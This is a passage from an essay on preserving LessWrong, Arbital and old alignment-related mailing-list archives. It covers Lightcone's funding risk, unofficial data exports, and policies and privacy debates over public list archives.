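LessWrong now holds Arbital's public pages, most of the old wiki and the Agent Foundations Forum's posts. They get much more attention there than on a mirror. About 4.2 million people visited LessWrong in 2025, and its new front-page feed shows old posts as well as new ones. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the site, complained that the feed showed too many old ones. Lightcone also spent eight months of staff time that year rewriting the site's code. Nobody did similar work on Arbital after 2017.

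But all this material now depends on one organisation's income. In December 2025 Lightcone announced that it needed about $2 million in donations for 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. It had spent $3.1 million of donations in 2025. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and its other non-profit projects, $0.4 million covered a shortfall at Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley, and $1 million went to a late interest payment on the venue's mortgage.

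Lightcone promised that if it closed, LessWrong's content would somehow end up "in a fine place", but it didn't say where. The promise is probably sincere, but an organisation that has just run out of money is badly placed to find a new host, negotiate terms and test an import. Choosing the recipient in advance would take almost no effort.

Lightcone Infrastructure did raise the money, though perhaps only narrowly. Its page *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 by June 2026, about $57,000 above the closing point, though more donations may have arrived by other routes. In November 2026, *The commons without the tragedy*, a page advertising Lightcone's new service for donors, still described Lightcone as running LessWrong.

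Advertising couldn't replace the donations. Lightcone estimated that ads would bring in about $40,000 a year, while LessWrong costs more than $1 million. But most of Lightcone's spending is on salaries, and old pages don't need a full staff. Mikhail Samin, who advised people not to donate, argued that supporting LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends. If he is right, somebody else could keep the pages available fairly cheaply after Lightcone closes, provided they have a copy.

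Several sites display LessWrong's pages, which makes this look more certain than it is. Bloom writes in *GreaterWrong Meta* that two LessWrong users maintain GreaterWrong independently, but that it gets its content through LessWrong's API, the interface that lets other programs request data. If LessWrong's database went offline, GreaterWrong would lose its source, though it might have some pages stored. The AI Alignment Forum runs on LessWrong's software and shows the same wiki pages, so a reader who finds the orthogonality page on all three sites may have found only one copy.

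The 2019 scrapes of Arbital are independent of LessWrong, but they are out of date and lack many of the comments and connections that the import preserved. It makes sense to keep LessWrong as the place where people read and repair the pages, and to give a recent export to other holders who have separate funding and servers and don't need LessWrong's API.

### Copying LessWrong from outside

Readers have asked for such an export since 2017, partly for safety and partly to do statistics on the site. The team thought then that a version without the private data wouldn't be too difficult to make if there was interest. Readers were interested, but the team doesn't seem to have published one. A team member later assured another reader, "we are not going to let the site data get lost!"

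Without an official export, people have to make their own copies. On 8 November 2023, a user who wanted to read LessWrong offline tried the downloading programs wget and then curl, but the server refused both with the error "403 Forbidden". A team member explained that a firewall rule from Amazon, which hosts LessWrong, had bad default settings. They said the team would fix it soon, and that meanwhile the user could get through by changing the name the program gave the server. They asked only that the user include a real name or project and not send requests too quickly.

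The reply was friendly, and the block was evidently a mistake. But an archive's crawler can't send a request for help when it gets an error. If the same rule had blocked one, the archive would have stopped getting new copies, and people might not have noticed until they needed them.

A much larger copy appeared in May 2026. Its makers used the API for four days and collected 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, according to the description of the data set, *lesswrong 260509*. Replies keep their place in each discussion, and every post has its date, score and original address. This is a good backup of LessWrong's posts, but it would be a poor basis for rebuilding the site:

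- It has no wiki pages, so Arbital's imported articles are missing.
- It has no revision histories, and it stores each post as HTML without separate image files.
- 1,510 posts, or 3.3%, have no author. Some of these came from older versions of the site.
- 4,118 comments have lost their place in the discussion.
- It omits "shortform" posts, the brief notes that users collect on one page.

The data set's makers found no licence for the posts and marked the licence "unknown". They also didn't check for personal information or remove any. An official export could solve both problems, because the site's team can ask authors for permission and knows which accounts people have deleted. Publishing one every year would take some work at first and very little afterwards.

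### Did people on open lists agree to be archived?

People were arguing about who should be able to search a mailing list's archive before most of the alignment sites existed. In November 1995 a member of Cypherpunks, a list on privacy and cryptography, worried that the search engine Lycos had made the list's archive searchable, though the member didn't mind a smaller audience searching it. Lance Cottrell replied, in *META: Lycos & Searchable archives* (1995), that anyone who posted to an open list was "shouting through a megaphone on a street corner", and that people who wanted privacy should use a remailer, a service that hides the sender's identity. Another subscriber predicted that search engines would soon turn up old remarks that could hurt job seekers and professors seeking tenure.

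Something like that happened on the Extropians list. In January 2023, Bostrom wrote in *Apology for an Old Email* that he had heard somebody was searching its archives for embarrassing material. He apologised for a 26-year-old email of his that contained a racial slur. Oxford University investigated and accepted that the apology was sincere. Bostrom thought it would probably have been best if everything on the list had been "buried and forgotten".

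Deleting the archive wouldn't have deleted the copies, though his wish is understandable. A partial archive could also have been worse for him than a complete one. He says he apologised for the email within 24 hours. If he did so on the list, readers can find the apology in the complete archive but not in a quoted extract.

Old subscribers also had less reason to expect exposure than Cottrell's megaphone suggests. In 1997 someone had to know about the list, find its archive and read through it. Boyd Kane's site, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, now displays all of one author's messages together and links some authors to their Wikipedia pages. That is very useful to historians and to anyone looking for something to hold against a particular person.

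Other communities have received removal requests. A former user of R-help, a mailing list about statistical software, asked its administrators to delete his old posts, saying he had been too young to understand the consequences. They refused. In *Privacy rights of an old user of this list*, one of them pointed to the notice that posts are public and will stay available "for many years". Another respondent admitted that he would also be glad to see some of his own old posts disappear, and hoped people would judge him on the balance of useful and foolish ones.

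A FreeBSD user who didn't know that Google would index the message made much the same request in *Request deletion of posts from Freebsd.org*. Anthony Atkielski put the objection best on another FreeBSD list in 2005, when he argued that people who join a mailing list agree to let other members read their posts, but not to a public archive. cpghost (2005) replied in *Mailinglist privacy* that software projects had archived their lists for so long that everyone ought to know.

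Most written policies side with cpghost:

- **Refusal.** PostgreSQL's *Archives Policy* (2019) rules out any changes, because the archive should be an accurate record and other organisations and subscribers have copies anyway. The Apache Software Foundation's *Public Forum Archive Policy* warns that posts may be public "for eternity".
- **Rare exceptions.** The Open Source Initiative's *Policy on Public Communications and Archives* says that the initiative denies most requests. It won't remove even a password, which the owner should simply change, and it warns that asking for a removal draws attention to the message.
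- **Removal for a price.** SQLite's *Information Disclosure Clean-up Policy* asks for a $100 donation to charity, since removal takes the developers a lot of time and is "mostly pointless" when others have copies.
- **Removal on request.** RootsWeb, a genealogy service, had a form on which people could ask it to remove their own posts. Austen (2009), in *Help with removing my messages*, recommended it to someone who feared for her safety after posting about six messages under her name.

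Neither SL4's archive nor Dai's copies seem to have a published policy. A reasonable one would keep messages from open lists but hide home addresses and phone numbers, and remove a message when its author gives a credible reason to fear harm. If an author is merely embarrassed, a site like Kane's could remove their name from its author list but leave their messages in the threads. This would make the messages harder to find while keeping the conversations complete.

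Private lists are different because their members were promised that their messages would stay private. Burch (1998), in *META*, confirmed that the Extropians list was at first open only to members of the Extropy Institute and other paying subscribers, most of whom knew one another. Nobody could forward a message without its author's permission. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that anyone who published an archive would therefore have to ask many people for permission or be blamed for not asking. He was fairly sure that nobody would publish one, and considered anything of value on the early list "essentially lost".

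Yudkowsky was horrified in 1999 to hear that nobody had archived the list's early years, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, because the list had an archive. But More had told a subscriber three years earlier that the first five years had none, so he may have meant only the later messages. If a private copy exists, its owner should ask the main authors before publishing anything. Many of them are easy to find, and permission from even a few dozen would allow some of the messages to be published.

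### Is everything worth saving?

Much of this writing is not very good. Gwern complained about SL4's repetition, and the LessWrong team left about thirty wiki pages behind, mostly on purpose. Bostrom makes the strongest argument against preserving old messages. He thinks people have since developed the good ideas from the Extropians list and written them up more readably, so what remains is mostly noise.

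He is probably right about the best-known ideas, but a later paper seldom records who first raised an objection, which alternatives people rejected or how confident they were at the time. An editor choosing the best messages of January 1999 could easily have left out Dai's reply proposing UDASSA.

Choosing what to hand over also saves very little space. The posts in the 2026 copy of LessWrong average about 19,000 characters of HTML and total roughly 0.9 gigabytes. The comments contain about 96 million words and add perhaps another 0.6 gigabytes, so twenty years of discussion would fit on a cheap memory stick. Dropping every post with a negative score would remove only 4% of posts.

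Selection takes much more work than storage. Ruby had to read and sort about 600 wiki pages, and still missed one that should have moved. The work was worthwhile because it determined what readers would see on the new site, and a wrong decision is easy to reverse while the old wiki is still online. Deleting pages based on the same judgements would have made every mistake permanent.

A public copy should leave out spam, stolen passwords and material that endangers someone. It makes sense to save everything else first and then choose what to recommend.

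The Cypherpunks list shows how useful a subscriber who keeps everything can be. In 2018 its archives had a gap from early 1999 to July 2013. *The Cypherpunks Mailing List archives must be preserved* (Busby, 2018) asked former subscribers for any messages they had, however few. Busby had already written to the person who ran the list's last server during that period, without success. Then a subscriber known as "juan" sent him what seemed to be an almost complete set of messages from 2000 to 2016. A similar appeal might well fill the gap in the Extropians archives.
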